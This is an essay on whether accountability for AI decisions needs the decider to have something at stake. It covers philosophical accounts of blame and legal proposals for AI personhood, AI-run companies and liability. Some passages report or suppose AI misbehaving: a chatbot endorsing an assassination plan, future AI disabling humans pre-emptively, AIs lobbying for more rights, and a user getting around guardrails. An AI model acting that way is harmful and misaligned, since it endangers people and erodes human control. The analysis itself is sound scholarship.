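# Does accountability for AI decisions require having something at stake?

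## What is accountability, and what does it mean to have something at stake?

Accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a manager. The actor has to explain its conduct, and the forum is entitled to question and judge that conduct and impose consequences. Hospitals, courts, welfare offices and armies now let artificial intelligence (AI) systems make or shape decisions once made by people who could lose a licence, a job or a reputation over a bad one. An AI system cannot lose these things, at least not in the way a doctor can. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is morally accountable when an AI system gets a serious decision wrong, whoever bears the consequences. Others think that an institution provides all the accountability worth having if it explains the decision, compensates the person harmed and fixes the fault.

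A much-quoted page, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course, reads: "A computer can never be held accountable, therefore a computer must never make a ...". Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, thinks the image first appeared online in a February 2017 tweet, whose author dated it to internal IBM training. Somebody had found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding a copy, which proves little because branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Still, a photograph and one person's word are about all the evidence for the date. IBM's own website nevertheless attributes the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" at the head of a January 2025 article by Bonderud, *AI decision-making*.

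Whether or not the page is genuine, its argument is incomplete. It doesn't define "accountable", and people can agree with it for unrelated reasons: because a computer can't explain itself, because no court can summon it, because nobody can dock its pay, or because it wouldn't mind if they did. Better engineering might solve the first problem without solving the last. The "therefore" also depends on an unstated premise, that whoever makes a decision must be the one who answers for it. Governments often depart from that rule, as when a minister takes the blame for a civil servant's decision.

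Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read chest scans. The system clears a patient's scan even though a cancer is visible on it. A radiologist signs the report, and the patient goes home. By the time anyone finds the tumour, it has spread, and it is too late for the treatment that would probably have worked. Who has to answer for this, and to whom?

### Actor, forum, account

Several writers on AI have borrowed their definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, wrote about the European Union. The definition involves an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, which may be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has a formal or informal obligation to tell the forum what it did and, especially after a failure, to explain and justify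 it. The forum can then ask whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate, and it can pass judgment. Finally, the actor may face consequences.

In the hospital, the clearest example would be a disciplinary tribunal that calls in the radiologist. Bovens also uses the example of medical tribunals, where the forum tries to establish how far an individual's work met professional standards.

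Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last step. Some think reporting, questioning and judging are enough, but Bovens argues that the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody imposes them, separates holding someone to account from a non-committal exchange of information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often can't punish anyone but can still be very good at getting redress, and because forums sometimes give rewards. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine or a prison sentence, or informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

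The definition is deliberately narrow. It excludes transparency, because a hospital that publishes its system's error rates isn't reporting to a specific person or group that can question it. It excludes consultation, because that happens before the decision. It also excludes many forms of control. For example, if the hospital's managers switch the system off, they haven't yet required anyone to explain anything.

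The word also has several everyday uses. A radiologist is accountable from her first day at work in the sense that a tribunal could call her in, even if no patient ever complains. The tribunal holds her to account only when it does call her in. Her colleagues may also describe her as accountable, meaning that she owns up to mistakes before anyone asks. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this last usage accountability as a virtue and contrasts it with accountability as a mechanism. The virtue usage is popular and vague. He cites a survey of the United States Congress between 2001 and 2006 that found 50 to 70 proposed bills with "accountability" in the title in every two-year term, most of which hardly used the word again, let alone defined it. A company that promises "accountable AI" is usually claiming the virtue, and it may be sincere even if no forum could make it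 explain any of its decisions.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies Bovens's scheme to AI as a chain of steps. Someone delegates a task to an AI system; a forum asks for an explanation and gets a response; the two sides may debate; the forum judges and then sanctions. Kun writes that without a sanction, "there is no accountability". He then adds updating the AI as a step, which most accounts leave out. In his view, reward and punishment are only tools, and the purpose of accountability is to steer future behaviour.

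His two main examples show where the chain can hold or break. In 2020 outside auditors examined pymetrics, a firm whose algorithms screened job applicants. Among other things, they checked whether the firm properly tested its models against a rule of thumb in American employment guidelines, which says that no group's hiring rate should fall below 80 per cent of the rate for the group hired most often. The firm's staff answered questions and helped with the code. The firm passed, but if the auditors had found a fault, it would have had 30 days to repair it before they published, and publication was the only sanction. In Houston, by contrast, a school district used a proprietary algorithm to rate its teachers and based merit pay and dismissals on the ratings, though neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software produced them. The teachers won in court about a decade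 after the algorithm was introduced.

Kun identifies the actor in two ways. Sometimes it is the AI itself, which he says people can't question or sanction, but in his working definition the forum questions "a responsible party" about the AI. In the pymetrics audit, the firm gave the account and its reputation was at risk, while any repair would have been made to the algorithm. When a human professional makes a decision, the same person explains it, stands to lose from it, and learns from it. With AI, these roles can be split between the system and the people responsible for it, and much of the disagreement about accountability is about whether that matters.

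Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, think the software itself could be the actor, and illustrate this with an invented earthquake. A robot delivers supplies many hours late. The human operator asks why it took a roundabout route, and it answers that a rescue robot was in the way. The operator then asks why it didn't request a new aerial map when an obstacle held it up. It answers that its rule is to request one only if the current map is at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. The operator accepts the account and cuts the age limit to one hour for every robot.

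Nearly everything on Bovens's list is there. The doubtful item is consequences, because the robot loses nothing when it is given a new map rule. Bovens didn't need to say whether a consequence must matter to whoever faces it, since he was writing about officials and agencies, and they generally do mind consequences. But his argument for including consequences seems to assume that they must matter. The threat of a sanction can only turn merely providing information into giving an account if the actor has some reason to avoid the sanction. Cranefield and Oren assume something similar when they predict that a rational software agent will put more resources into goals it is accountable for, to avoid penalties.

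### Causing harm, paying for it, being to blame

Most of that concerns institutions and procedures, whereas moral accountability means being an appropriate target of blame, and of demands for apology and amends, for what one did. This is different from causing a harm or being liable for it.

Someone can cause harm without being to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused it but may be blameless. A small child can cause a disaster without being the kind of agent anyone could blame. The hospital's AI system was one of the causes of the missed cancer, but so was the scanner, and being a cause isn't enough to make either of them accountable.

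Liability is a legal duty to pay or bear a penalty for a harm. It can exist without moral fault, and the law on when it does for AI varies by country. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) summarises the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's argument that people can have to answer for what their subordinate, pet or machine did without being responsible for it themselves. So the hospital might owe the patient compensation even if everyone there had worked carefully. Someone can also be at fault without being liable. If a radiologist signs a report without opening the file because she wants to go home, and the scan happens to be clean, she has harmed nobody and probably owes nobody money, but the patient would still be right to be angry if he found out.

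That anger is an example of what P. F. Strawson called the reactive attitudes in his 1962 paper *Freedom and Resentment*. These are responses such as resentment, indignation, gratitude and guilt, by which people hold one another responsible. They are reactions to the quality of another person's will, which is why an honest misreading and an unopened file feel different to the patient even though the tumour is the same size. A good excuse ("the mark looked exactly like a blood vessel") removes the resentment for that act, but people can still resent the radiologist for other acts. An exemption, such as small children get, means that people don't hold someone responsible at all, either temporarily or permanently. Strawson thought people adopt an objective attitude towards the exempt, and see something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained".

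Some people think that retraining a model is a way of holding it to account. A commenter on Andy Masley's blog argued that AI escapes accountability only if the word means punishment that really hurts. What matters, the commenter said, is having some way to change bad behaviour, and AI training is one. On Strawson's view, training is the alternative to holding someone responsible. But the commenter's idea has a precedent in Moritz Schlick, who argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible is just asking where to apply a motive so that reward and punishment will work. Critics reply that such a view could in rare cases justify blaming someone known to be innocent. R. Jay Wallace also argued that it leaves out the attitude in blame, which is directed at the wrongdoer for what they have already done. The worry about innocents loses some force when the target is a machine, but Wallace's objection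 still applies, because a patient who resents what happened is not trying to improve the next version of the model.

In a 1996 paper, Gary Watson distinguished two sides of moral responsibility, attributability and accountability. An act is attributable to a person when it expresses what she values, and so reveals something about her as a moral agent. Accountability also involves other people, who demand certain conduct of her and treat her adversely if she falls short. Because adverse treatment has to be fair, accountability may have conditions that attributability lacks. On Watson's view, someone with a terrible upbringing may do a cruel thing that is fully attributable to him and still deserve a softer response.

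David Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added answerability to attributability and accountability. Broadly, someone is answerable for a decision if others can legitimately demand a response for it, whether or not she is to blame. In Shoemaker's version, others may assess the reasons a person takes to justify her act and think better or worse of her for them. Holding her accountable means sanctioning her for flouting a demand that defines the relationship, if only by showing anger. In his example of a married couple, George gives Martha her least favourite flowers every anniversary, despite heavy hints. She is privately disappointed and holds him answerable. She holds him accountable when she finds proof of his affairs and swings a golf club at him.

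In a reply, Angela Smith (2012) thinks there is only one kind of moral responsibility here, answerability. In her retelling, Martha finally loses her temper about the flowers. George is the same man doing the same thing, so Smith argues that Martha's anger can't change the kind of responsibility he has. For Smith, the golf club reflects only a worse failing on George's part.

The disagreement between Shoemaker and Smith matters for AI. If Shoemaker is right, a system might be able to give and defend reasons without being the sort of thing anyone can sanction. It would then be answerable but not accountable. If Smith is right, any system that really was answerable would already meet the basic condition for blame. But her standard for answerability is demanding. The agent's conduct has to reflect its own judgments about what counts as a reason, and a plausible explanation printed next to a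 cleared scan wouldn't establish that.

Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument that AI leaves nobody to blame. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022), he argued that people can fairly be blamed for a bad outcome only if they could to some extent predict and control it, and that machines that learn can take that ability away. Since the machine isn't a fitting target of blame either, the result is what Matthias called a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) sorts the replies. Some philosophers say that somebody does meet the usual conditions for blame if we look carefully. Some say that these harms are accidents and the urge to blame is a mistake. Others would change the conditions for blame.

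Matthias's responsibility gap comes from a lack of control, and having something at stake doesn't give a person more control. A radiologist might lose her career over a missed cancer even if she had no way of knowing that the AI system would fail on that scan. Ending her career would give the patient someone to accuse, but it wouldn't make her any more to blame.

### Felt, functional and formative stakes

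The radiologist has three kinds of stake in her decisions. They occur together in her case, which is probably why nobody used to need separate names for them. She dreads the hearing and is ashamed in front of the patient. These are felt stakes, things an agent can lose in a way that it experiences as bad. She may also lose her licence and her income, which are functional stakes because losing them sets back an agent's goals whether or not the agent feels anything about it. Finally, having met the patient, she may read scans differently for the rest of her career. This is a formative stake, an agent's openness to being changed, as an agent, by the outcomes of its decisions and by how others respond.

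In people too, losing something and changing as a person can happen separately. A surgeon without a conscience can lose a licence he needed, feel no remorse, and go on to cut corners somewhere else. A doctor whose patient forgives him at once, and whose employer never finds out, may lose nothing and still be changed by what happened.

"Accountability requires stakes" therefore means different things depending on which stakes are meant. If they are felt stakes, only beings with experiences can be accountable, which rules out any AI system that isn't conscious. Read literally, it also rules out the hospital, because a corporation has no feelings apart from those of the people in it, so anyone who uses this argument against machines has to explain how it applies to companies. One reason to accept it anyway comes from the nature of blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher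 Gideon Rosen's view that resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer. If so, it makes no sense to resent something that can't suffer. Peter Graham argues that resentment includes only the thought that someone has violated a moral requirement of respect, and on that account resenting someone doesn't imply thinking they deserve to suffer.

The claim is much weaker if it requires only functional stakes. The hospital easily meets that requirement. A program that only scores scans probably doesn't, but a software agent with long-running goals and a budget that others could cut might, whether or not it is conscious. The IBM page's "never" then looks wrong, since engineers could presumably build such stakes in. Something like a functional stake may be all that Bovens's argument about sanctions needs for institutional accountability. Many people will still feel that this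 makes accountability too easy, and that having a budget to protect doesn't make a program more accountable, probably because they are thinking of moral accountability.

The formative version is about change more than loss. Kun's final step, the update, might count as such a change, but engineers carry it out, and it is reasonable to ask whether retraining changes a model as an agent or replaces it with another. A closely related idea underlies what Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant call the vulnerability gap, in which no one behind an automated decision is exposed to the response of the person it harms.

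In the hospital there are at least four candidates to answer, and they have very different things to lose.

| Who might answer | Felt stake | Functional stake | Formative stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | None, unless it has experiences | Its place in the hospital, if it has goals which that loss would set back | Retraining could alter it; whether that changes it as an agent is open |
| Radiologist | Shame, fear, sorrow for the patient | Licence, income, standing | How she reads scans and how far she trusts the system |
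| Hospital | None of its own, though its staff have plenty | Money, accreditation, patients | Its procedures and habits |
| Developer | None of its own, though its staff may | Contracts, sales, reputation | How it designs and tests the next version |

With this many candidates, the case also runs into the problem of many hands, in which many people each contribute a little to a harm and no one seems to answer for the whole. Bovens describes several ways a forum can respond. It can treat the organisation as the actor and ignore who did what. It can hold the head of the hospital to blame. It can pick any member of the group and hold that person to account for all of the harm, which he thinks is seldom fair. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which he considers morally the best option and which takes the most work. The consultant Guy Pearce, whom Bonderud interviewed, argues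 that "everyone can't end up in jail", and so doubts that spreading accountability over a whole organisation works.

In this case too, what each party has at stake doesn't match how much control it had. The radiologist stands to feel the outcome most, but she had no part in training the system and may have had only minutes for each scan. The developer could have tested the system on more tumours like this one, but its engineers will probably never meet the patient. The hospital chose the system and decided how much time its radiologists would get to check it. The system made the decisive judgement and may have nothing at stake.

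## Can an AI system be made legally liable without being morally accountable?

Suppose a court orders the hospital to pay the patient for the missed cancer. The hospital pays, although it can't feel sorry and nobody expects it to. The law treats the hospital as a legal person, which means only that it can have rights and duties of its own. It can own a building, owe tax and lose a lawsuit, and it remains the same legal person after all its directors have left.

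Lawyers have worked with artificial persons for a long time. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) discusses Pope Innocent IV's 1250 commentary on Church law, the traditional source of the idea that a monastery could hold rights as a *persona ficta*, a made-up person. A monastery could own land, but its rights were of a different kind from a monk's because it had no soul. For the same reason, Innocent held that the Church couldn't impose excommunication, its severest moral penalty, on a corporate body.

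A court can order a hospital to pay damages without settling the disputed question of whether a hospital can be to blame, because most of the purposes of liability don't require a guilty party. Compensation is worth the same to the injured person whoever pays it. Deterrence works as long as the people who run the hospital would rather keep the money.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) write in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the law creates fictional persons, such as companies, but only recognises natural persons, such as human beings. A legislature can abolish a company by abolishing its legal form, whereas a human being it stops recognising still exists and has been wronged. AI systems are currently neither kind of person. They write that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter.

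### What a court would need

To make an AI system a defendant, the law would have to give it some of what a company has. It would need an entry in a register so that people could find it and a court could tell which system was being sued. It would need money or insurance, because otherwise a claimant who won could not collect. Someone, or something, would also need the authority to receive court papers and to fight or settle the case.

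Registering AI systems is hard because it can be unclear what counts as one system. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies, while a group of cheap agents looks for nearby access points. Three months later, the FBI visits because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the cheap agents no longer exist, and no one admits to running the copy that approved the route. It is unclear whether there were eighteen assistants or one, and whether the other companies' models counted as part of the system.

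Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI systems. "Thin" identity connects each thing an AI system does to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with reasonably coherent goals, so that a penalty can reach the unit that misbehaved. They illustrate the second kind with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna is punished whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets her way, Anna will start confessing to Betty's crimes.

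Many legal rules also depend on what the defendant knew or intended, and these rules don't cover AI systems. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into royal grounds with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a Replika chatbot about his plan, and it replied "That's very wise". Krook (2026) writes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that a human who had encouraged him like this would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since an English court has said that even answering "oh goody" to a murder plan would be enough. But the chatbot is not a legal person and, as far as criminal law is concerned, has no mind that could be guilty.

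Legislators can get around this by stipulating what an AI agent knew and intended. The Delaware House of Representatives' draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create a new kind of company run by an AI agent. It would presume that the agent knows any fact it holds or can derive from its training, and that it intended whatever it did, along with any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. A court could apply these presumptions without believing that the agent meant any harm or deciding what, if anything, goes on inside it.

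### The proposals

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) calls Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) the seminal article on artificial agents and the law. Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. One objection was that an AI couldn't pay for the losses if it managed the property badly. Solum answered that if an insurer would cover the AI at a reasonable price, the AI could for practical purposes take on a trustee's duty and liability. He discussed separately whether an AI could claim constitutional rights, such as the right not to be a slave. On the trustee argument, an insurable AI could be liable even if no one could blame it.

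In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List starts from the claim that corporations are non-human agents that pursue goals and, he believes, can be morally responsible. He thinks an AI system could be responsible too if it could make moral judgments about its options and act on them, had the information it needed to do so, and controlled what it did. List doesn't include feelings among these conditions. Legal personhood would have a practical benefit, because a system with its own funds or insurance could pay for the harm it caused. List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if there is an arrangement for someone else to take on the liability, or both.

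His "or" matters because a hospital could satisfy the second option with an ordinary contract under which the developer pays for mistakes. Under that contract, the system would be no more a moral agent than the scanner is. Only the first option involves moral accountability, and it is as hard to check as Angela Smith's standard for answerability.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue for giving AI systems rights in order to protect people. They expect that future AI systems able to carry out long-term plans will by default have goals that humans don't want. They think this puts humans and such systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off at peace. Current law makes this worse in their view, because an AI that can't own property or make a binding agreement has nothing to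 gain from keeping the peace. They propose to let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries. Each side could then profit from trading repeatedly with the other, and an AI that attacked would lose both its property and its future trade. This stake is purely functional, because an AI that experienced nothing would have the same reason to cooperate, provided it pursued its goals competently.

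*How to Count AIs*, which Salib and Goldstein wrote with Yonathan Arbel, turns the idea into a form of company, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp. Humans own the A-corp and AI systems run it. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The law requires its owners to disclose who they are. At setup, an AI manager receives a secret digital key. An action counts as the A-corp's only if it is signed with that key or with a more limited token issued from it. The manager might give one copy of itself a token to inspect a network without changing anything, and another a token to spend up to $100. After an accident, investigators can follow the signatures back to the A-corp and its owners. The A-corp can't argue that a junior agent exceeded its authority, because the law doesn't recognize junior agents.

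For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on money. An AI agent needs resources, above all computing power, to pursue any goal, and it would hold them through its A-corp. It would therefore be careful about sharing the key with agents that have other goals, since they might spend everything. A-corps that weren't careful would run out of money and disappear. The surviving A-corps should each have coherent goals, and a fine would make those goals harder to achieve. For this to work, an agent only has to recognise that it can't achieve its goals without resources. It doesn't have to care about its own existence or fear the penalty.

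Arbel and colleagues say they aren't claiming that AI systems are conscious or are persons whose desires matter morally. They compare the situation to a Wal-Mart employee going on a murderous rampage. It would be odd if the law could act only against Wal-Mart, when the employee knew the plan and could have stopped without giving anything up. The comparison works for deterrence but fits accountability less well, because people want to punish a murderer for reasons that go well beyond discouraging other employees.

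Kolt doubts that incentives will work this well, arguing that incentive design, monitoring and enforcement may all fail with agents that act at enormous speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret. How AI systems respond to rewards and penalties is an empirical question, but in theory the A-corp works only if its agent plans far enough ahead for future financial losses to affect its current decisions.

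Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers to solve some problem. They prefer this approach to asking what AI systems really are. A community can confer some of these rights and responsibilities without the others, and they suggest combinations such as "sanctionability without suffrage". In their main example, an AI agent earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies, so there may be nobody to sue if it harms someone.

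Leibo and colleagues suggest treating ownerless AI agents much as maritime law treats ships. Shipowners are often far away or hidden behind a chain of companies, so the law lets a claimant bring a case against the vessel itself. If nobody turns up to pay, the court can sell the ship. Under their proposal, a court could similarly seize an ownerless agent's money or "arrest" its software.

Alexander and colleagues reject this reading of the law. American courts have heard cases against 422 casks of wine and against a consignment of Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness, and nobody concluded that the wine had rights or duties. Such a case gives the court power over property when the people with an interest in it are absent or unknown. The ship analogy is also weak because arresting a ship puts pressure on an owner who wants it back, and the ownerless agent has no owner to pressure.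 Seizing the agent's money would compensate the victim, and switching it off would stop the harm, but neither would be a deterrent unless the agent itself had something to lose.

Leibo and colleagues' view of moral accountability is also the hardest to classify. List claims that AI systems can be morally accountable under certain conditions, and Arbel and colleagues set the question aside. Leibo and colleagues think moral and legal personhood are both statuses that communities confer, so for them there is no deeper fact about whether the agent deserved its penalty. Anyone who thinks resentment can be mistaken, as when the radiologist turns out to have done nothing wrong, will find that hard to accept.

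| Proposal | What the AI system would get | Is it morally accountable? |
|---|---|---|
| Solum | A trustee's duties, backed by insurance | Not needed for liability |
| List | Responsibility and limited personhood, with funds to pay | Yes, if it can judge and act as a moral agent |
| Salib and Goldstein | Contracts, property and the right to sue | Not needed; the aim is human safety |
| Arbel and colleagues | Control of a company that owns assets | Expressly put aside |
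| Leibo and colleagues | Whichever rights and duties solve the problem | Moral status is itself something communities confer |

### How much does the entity have to lose?

All these schemes depend on having enough money in the right place. Suppose an AI-run company can spend $50,000 on extra testing that cuts its chance of causing a $10 million harm from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The testing prevents $90,000 of harm on average, so it is worth doing.

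But the company cannot pay more than it owns. The testing saves it 0.9 per cent of what it would actually have to pay.

| Money available to pay | Expected payment without testing | Expected payment with testing | Saving | Worth $50,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 | Yes |
| $5.6 million | $56,000 | $5,600 | $50,400 | Just |
| $1 million | $10,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 | No |
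| $100,000 | $1,000 | $100 | $900 | No |

A company with $100,000 would spend $50,000 on tests to save an expected $900. Although it is liable for the full $10 million, it has no financial reason to run them. The tests would be financially worthwhile only if the company had more than about $5.6 million ($50,000 divided by 0.009).

The company may have more to lose than the cash in its bank account. If it expected to earn $6 million over the coming years and bankruptcy would end it, it would lose those earnings too, so the testing might be worthwhile even when the company has little cash. This is close to what Arbel and colleagues have in mind when they describe the AI manager guarding its resources. But the incentive depends on the model being unable to start again under a new registration. If it can, bankruptcy costs it little more than the registration fee.

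Insurance can replace assets, as Solum suggested, though the incentive to test then comes from lower premiums. An insurer that covers the full $10 million would have to charge about $100,000 for an untested system and $10,000 for a tested one, before its own costs. A company would then save $90,000 in premiums by spending $50,000 on testing. But the insurer has to be able to tell whether the company tested the system and did it well. If it can't, a company that tests pays the same premium as one that doesn't, and is $50,000 worse off.

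### Splitting up and starting again

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank thinks AI entities would make these problems much worse than they are for ordinary firms. He argues that creating another AI entity costs almost nothing, so owners can split one business into many thinly funded ones (Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

Suppose an owner has $10 million and ten AI systems, each posing the risk described above. If one company runs all ten, a single accident could cost the owner everything, and testing each system saves the owner more than $80,000. (The saving is slightly less than $90,000 because another accident may already have emptied the account.) If the owner instead splits the same money and systems among ten companies with $1 million each, testing saves only $9,000 per system. That is less than the test costs, so no company does it.

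Arbel and colleagues anticipate this worry. They reply that registering and funding each new A-corp would cost money and that splitting up would interfere with running the business, and they point out that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. That argument is reasonable for a telephone company, whose subsidiaries need staff and offices, but less reassuring for software. Zucca argues that even entities of a few units each would preserve most of the protection from liability. A business wouldn't need millions of subsidiaries, since ten would be enough in the example.

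Zucca's second point is about entities that run on the same underlying model. One defect can make them all fail at once, so the ten systems might cause $100 million of harm in the same week. The model's developer is best placed to prevent this, but bears only a small part of the loss under present rules. Zucca calculates that the developer would take enough care only if it had to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using the model couldn't pay. If nobody can observe its safety work, it would have to pay for all the harm the model's defects cause. He compares this to securitisation, in which regulators make a bank that sells bundles of loans keep 5 per cent of the risk.

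Ordinary capital rules don't solve this either. European insurance regulation requires firms to hold enough capital to survive 99.5 per cent of years. That standard doesn't cover a shared failure that happens once in a thousand years, so a firm can satisfy the regulator and still have almost no reason to prevent one.

Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could still work if courts added up the liabilities of entities under common control, if developers paid for defects in their models and held capital to do so, and if regulators judged capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency. These remedies look sensible, but most of them work by giving owners and developers something to lose again. Once a court can look through the ten companies to the person behind them, the separate legal personality of each AI system matters much less. It still provides a name to sue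 and an account to draw on, which may be useful, but the owners and developers are the ones with a reason to be careful.

### A shield for owners

*Of, for, and by the People* (2017), by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, accepts that a legal system could make a robot a legal person, but warns that people would use robots to protect themselves from liability, and that victims might be unable to hold the robot itself to account. Creditors faced a similar problem when the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to stabilise the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985. The British courts eventually held that its member states didn't have to pay its debts.

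*Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) argues that machines aren't the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. It also argues that the right legal comparison for robot rights is corporate rights, which it says have mainly strengthened capital against workers, consumers and voters.

Companies already try to avoid liability for what their AI systems say, even though those systems aren't legal persons. When the mother of a fourteen-year-old who had killed himself sued Character.AI, the company argued that its chatbot's words were speech that users had a constitutional right to receive, and that product-liability law didn't apply because it offered a service. The judge accepted neither argument in May 2025, as Schneier (2026) reports in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*. In a similar case, OpenAI argued, among other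 things, that the claims would restrain protected speech and that the boy in that case had got around ChatGPT's guardrails. Legal personhood for chatbots would have given either company another argument to try.

The A-corp proposal limits owners' liability to what they have invested. Arbel and colleagues defend this partly as a way to get people to use A-corps at all. They add that courts can still make owners pay personally if they underfund the company, mix its money with their own or use it to hide fraud. Anyone who orders an A-corp to do wrong, or carelessly builds a harmful system, also remains personally liable. Where no human could practicably have prevented the harm, Arbel and colleagues doubt that making someone pay would be fair or useful.

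Limited liability does little damage if the owner had no precaution available. But owners choose which system to use, how much to test it, what to let it do and how much money to leave in the company. In the worked example, spending $50,000 would largely prevent the harm, but limited liability makes that spending unattractive to the owner. A rule that treated $100,000 as obvious underfunding for a business that could do $10 million of damage would fix much of this problem. Arbel and colleagues would probably agree, since they want courts to be aggressive in making owners pay and say that the law could move to unlimited liability if experience shows it is needed.

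### The case against any AI personhood

Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre object to giving AI systems legal personhood. *The Rights Monster* distinguishes natural personhood, which a being deserves because of what it is, from the juristic personhood of companies. They argue that an AI could deserve natural personhood only if it were a single, lasting subject of experiences that could be good or bad for it. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one wouldn't be such a subject, because these systems run as many copies.

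This does not apply to the A-corp, because nobody claims that an A-corp deserves its rights. Hoel and Aguirre's argument against juristic personhood is about power. Hoel (2026) worries in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that an AI running a company would in effect inherit the rights companies have built up over several hundred years, including the right to spend money on influencing American elections. AI systems are also easier to humanise than companies and can argue for themselves. Hoel expects that some will use almost any rights they are given to press for more.

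Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, answer the fear that nobody could legally turn off an AI that had rights. They argue that even if the law recognised a future AI as a natural person, American rules on balancing rights and on fair procedure would allow a mandatory off-switch. The switch would suspend the system and store its weights and state so that someone could restart it later. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Their argument is persuasive about shutdown, but it doesn't deal with election spending, and a legal right to use the switch is little help against a company that has made itself too valuable to suspend.

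Both camps support registration. Hoel and Aguirre want natural persons to keep control of AI systems, and they want those systems registered and their decisions readable in court, so that nobody can use an AI as a shield. A-corps would also be registered, with named human owners and a signed record of who authorised what. The two camps disagree mainly over who should hold the assets and run the business. Registration alone would provide much of thin identity without giving an AI system anything to lose.

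### Where the law stands

In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several options, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Robots with this status would have to compensate for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against this status the following year. The Commission never proposed it, and in October 2020 the Parliament said that giving AI systems legal personality was unnecessary.

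Hoel and Aguirre count at least four American states that deny AI systems legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These three statutes also deny personhood to animals and inanimate objects, which suggests that legislators were thinking at least as much about lawsuits on behalf of rivers and lakes as about chatbots. Such a ban stops a court from treating an AI system as a legal person, but it may not affect an ordinary company that has an AI system make its decisions, because the legal person is the company.

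Delaware's draft uses that second route. It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, with a single owner and an AI agent as manager. The agent would count as a "person" only in that role. At first, AICs could exist only in a "sandbox", a 30-month supervised trial in which each company would have up to 24 months to complete its test. The owner would have to be able to shut the agent down, and would remain subject to criminal and consumer-protection law. Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose that it and its owner have certain "protections or liability shields".

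The draft requires each AIC to have enough capital for its business and to hold a minimum amount of cash, which the Secretary of State would set. In the worked example, an AIC would run the tests if the minimum were $6 million and skip them if it were $100,000, so a good deal of the deterrence depends on the amount the Secretary chooses.

The same official, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, would chair the committee that admits companies to the trial. She and John Nay, chief executive of the firm Norm Ai, set out the case for the AIC in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). They argue that a legal identity would give the law "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach" (as printed in Fortune, 2026) and make the agent's conduct "visible, traceable, and accountable". But under the draft, records that companies submit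 to the committee wouldn't be public, and courts couldn't review the committee's decisions under the state's usual administrative procedure. Public agencies and law enforcement could still see the records, so there would be a forum for accountability, but a customer or a journalist would have trouble using it.

*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature as of 19 November 2026. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October asking for documents about the plan.

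### What paying doesn't settle

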